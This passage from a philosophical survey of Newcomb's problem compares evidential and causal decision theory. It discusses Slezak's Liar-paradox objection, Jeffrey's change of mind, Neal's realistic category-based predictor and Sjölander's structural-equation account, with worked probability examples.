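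The conflict therefore arises at almost any accuracy, and Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring. A fuller version of the paper, also titled *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, calls a game "over-played" if the players' separate choices may not fit any single probability distribution. On this view, whoever poses Newcomb's problem must specify one of the two games, and the paradox then disappears.

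The mathematics is correct, but a two-boxer doesn't have to assume that her act is statistically independent of the forecast. The table gives the joint probabilities for the example above.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 45% | 5% |
| Takes both boxes | 5% | 45% |

EDT uses each row separately, which gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. CDT adds up each column. This gives a 50% probability that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The two theories recommend different choices even though both calculations use the same four probabilities.

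Neal similarly replies that a forecast can be correlated with the act without being caused by it. Neal also objects that a forecast statistically independent of the act shows no skill, so Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. Wolpert and Benford treat Realist's freedom as the power to choose a probability unrelated to the forecast. A two-boxer needs only the weaker claim that taking the small box doesn't remove anything from the large one.

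They also conclude that nothing changes if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the player chooses. A follower of CDT can agree if the algorithm still has to infer the choice from earlier evidence. But if the algorithm can observe the choice, taking one box causes it to fill that box, so CDT recommends taking one box. The joint probabilities could be the same in both cases, so a follower of CDT can't use them to tell which case she is in.

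### Whether Newcomb's problem is a Liar paradox

Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, claims that the conditions of the choice are logically impossible. He compares them to the Liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Such paradoxes combine self-reference with negation. Slezak says Newcomb's problem refers to itself because the player thinks about a predictor whose forecast depends on the player's thinking.

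To bring out the negation, Slezak changes the game. There are now two closed boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the one it expects the player to leave. If she decides on one box, the money is probably in the other, so she should switch. The predictor will have foreseen this too, so she should switch back, and so on. Her best choice is always the one she has decided against. Slezak thinks that the original problem has essentially the same form. In Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, he writes it out as follows:

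1. I choose the opposite of what the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts what I choose.
3. Therefore I choose the opposite of what I choose.

The first line is the contrarian policy. Newcomb's problem doesn't require the player to follow it, and she couldn't do so without knowing the forecast. Slezak's altered game rewards her for falsifying either forecast, as Death in Damascus does. In the original game, a player who chooses based on the payoffs still wants both boxes if she thinks the demon has forecast two-boxing. So the original game lacks the negation, and Slezak notes that self-reference without negation can be harmless, as in "This sentence is true".

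The altered game isn't contradictory either. The player can take a box and find it empty, in which case the forecast was right. Also, Slezak's demon is right only 95% of the time, so the second line is sometimes false.

Slezak objects to explaining the demon's success by a brain state that causes both the forecast and the later choice. If the demon examines an earlier state, the player might change her mind afterwards, and he thinks only the state at the moment of decision is relevant. But some players could change their minds and the predictor could still be right 19 times in 20.

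Slezak also proposes an experiment in which a computer could fill the box or leave it empty before the player consciously chooses. It would use a signal from electrodes on the scalp, which can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act. Neal considers this prediction far too late, because the player must have ample time to think after the box's contents are fixed. The proposal also counts against Slezak's main claim. He says the apparatus would present exactly the same choice problem, and no apparatus could do that if the problem were logically impossible.

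In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) responds to self-reference less drastically, by adopting a principle against cycles in choice. The principle is modelled on the rules that Bertrand Russell and others used to avoid logical paradoxes. It restricts how agents may predict their own choices and which prior probabilities they may have. A player may still think about the predictor, as long as she doesn't treat her own choice as already settled.

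### Jeffrey's change of mind

Richard Jeffrey, whose work EDT descends from, spent years trying to reconcile his theory with two-boxing, including through his test of ratifiability. By 2004 he had concluded that Newcomb's problem was not a genuine decision problem. Slezak quotes him comparing such problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, which seems to climb all the way round yet ends where it began.

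Jeffrey argues that a person makes a real decision only if she can regard her choice as a cause of what happens. In a Newcomb problem, he says, she has so much evidence linking her act to the contents of the box that she cannot regard her choice this way. He concludes that she is more like a spectator who learns what she is going to do and what it indicates.

The second premise is most plausible when the predictor almost never fails. But EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor correctly predicts only 51% of one-boxers and 51% of two-boxers. EDT then values one-boxing at $510,000 and two-boxing at $491,000. It is hard to believe that such a weak correlation prevents anyone from making a decision. Even with a much better predictor, the player can see that her choice determines whether she gets the $1,000. Jeffrey could still say that a near-perfect predictor undermines her sense of choosing,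 but this would not remove the disagreement at lower accuracies.

### A predictor that somebody could build

In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez, another sceptic, challenged defenders of Newcomb's problem to describe a case in full and explain how a rational player could come to have the required probabilities. Neal takes up the challenge in an August 2026 paper, using a predictor that needs no new technology.

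The predictor examines each player and assigns her to a category. One category might contain people born in North America who are under 180 cm tall, have never studied philosophy and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. The attributes don't have to cause anyone's choice, as long as one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others. For category i, let

- wᵢ be its share of all players
- qᵢ be the fraction of its members who take one box
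- pᵢ be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member.

The accuracies about one-boxers and two-boxers are then

r₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

r₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ.

The predictor chooses the pᵢ so that r₁ and r₂ are equal, which usually requires making some forecasts at random. In Neal's first example, 80% of players belong to a category where 5% take one box, and 20% to a category where 55% do. The balanced predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller category and forecasts it 13.9% of the time for the larger one. The table compares this predictor with two simpler methods.

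| Method | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast two-boxing | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Forecast the commoner act in each category | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
| Neal's balanced method | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% |

The balanced method has the lowest overall accuracy, but it is the only one whose accuracy is the same whichever act the player chooses.

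Accuracy reaches 70.7% in an example with three categories of players and 94.1% in another with two. In the two-category example, a tenth of the players belong to a category where 40% take one box, and everyone else takes both. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94.1% of that category and for nobody outside it. It is right about 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers, but only 40% of its one-boxing forecasts come true.

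Neal invented these populations, so the percentages only illustrate what the method could achieve. To find the real fractions, the predictor would have to deceive people. It would tell one group that it was already, say, 70% accurate, perhaps bribe others to confirm this, and record what the group chose. If the results didn't allow 70% accuracy, it would try again with a new group and a lower figure.

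The predictor is therefore looking for a self-consistent accuracy, one that it can achieve when players believe it. Neal admits that there might be none above 50%. People who are told the predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that allows only 65%, people who are told 65% might allow only 60%, and so on. Neal thinks this unlikely, since there is little reason to expect people to become less predictable whenever the stated accuracy is lower.

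A little real evidence comes from Shafir and Tversky, who looked back at their data and found that a simple rule based on earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

### What a player should believe about it

An accuracy measured across all players may not be the right probability for a particular player. Neal therefore also requires that nothing else a player knows should change how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right, given her act. A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger violates this requirement. In it, a philosophy student faces an oracle that is right 99% of the time and that asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer that the large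 box is empty. This puts her in much the same position as if the box were transparent, and a contrarian in her place could take only that box and make the forecast false.

The same thing happens if a player knows her category and how the predictor treats it. In Neal's first example, a member of the larger category would think the million had a 13.9% chance of being there whatever she did, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

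If the categories depend on something like a gene variant or brain volume, the player may not know which one she is in, and her choice is then evidence about it. A player who takes one box has a 73.3% chance of belonging to the smaller category, and one who takes both has a 10.6% chance. Given the predictor's method, the probability that the box is full, which Bermúdez asked for, is then 77% for the one-boxer and 23% for the two-boxer.

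A player who knows her category may still face a Newcomb problem if she doesn't know how many of its members take one box. Suppose there are two categories, the predictor is 70% accurate, and she starts with no idea which act is more common in either category. If the categories are the same size, she should be exactly 70% confident in the forecast. If one contains 80% of the players, she should be about 72% confident if she belongs to the larger category and about 63% confident if she belongs to the smaller one.

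Different starting beliefs can make the forecast's accuracy less even between the two choices. In one of Neal's examples, a member of the smaller category should give the forecast a 76.9% chance of being right if she takes one box and only 28.7% if she takes both. These sum to 1.056, which is above 1.001, so EDT still recommends one box.

Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts to be nearly perfect. The player could not then tell whether she was real or simulated, and Neal thinks that CDT would recommend taking one box. Whether 99% accuracy also requires simulation depends on the population. If people fell into two equal groups, one with 99% one-boxers and the other with 99% two-boxers, the predictor could reach 99% just by knowing each player's group, but no one has found such groups.

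Neal thinks that once the mechanism is clear, everyone should see that taking both boxes is rational. A one-boxer can accept every calculation here and still disagree, because EDT uses the same probabilities. The construction does answer the objection that no real player could face the problem.

### Specifying the causes

Neal's predictor would lose its accuracy if people changed how they decide and their categories stayed the same. Sjölander's paper of June 2026 makes this part of what a statement of the problem has to settle. It describes the problem with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term of its own. Let G stand for facts such as age and education, D for the agent's decision theory and M for the agent's beliefs about the set-up. Leaving out the random terms, the main equations are

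- Y = f(G, D)
- A = g(G, D, M)
- U = $1,000 if A is two-boxing, plus $1,000,000 if Y is one-boxing.

The forecast and the act are correlated because both depend on G and D. The forecast doesn't depend on the act, and the agent can't see the forecast, so the act doesn't depend on it either. Wolpert and Benford's two-variable model leaves out this distinction between correlation and direct dependence.

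You can't tell from an accuracy figure how much of the correlation comes from D. Suppose half the population follows EDT and half follows CDT, and the two halves had different schooling. One predictor uses schooling and another uses neural activity, and each predicts 99% of each half correctly. If everyone then adopts CDT, the first predictor still fills the box for about half the players, so its accuracy drops to about 50% and the average player gets about $501,000. The second predictor detects the change and remains 99% accurate, so the average player gets $11,000.

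The problem therefore has to specify whether the agent's decision theory affects the forecast, and how strongly. If the theory tells agents to randomise, Sjölander also needs to know how the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises with the agent's chance of two-boxing.

With transparent boxes, Y becomes one of the causes of A. The equations still have a solution for every player, because they determine the forecast before the act. For a contrarian, the forecast in that solution is false. A contradiction can arise only if someone also stipulates how often the forecasts are right. For example, if 3% of the players are contrarian and the forecasts are unconditional, the accuracy can't be 99%, whatever the predictor examines.
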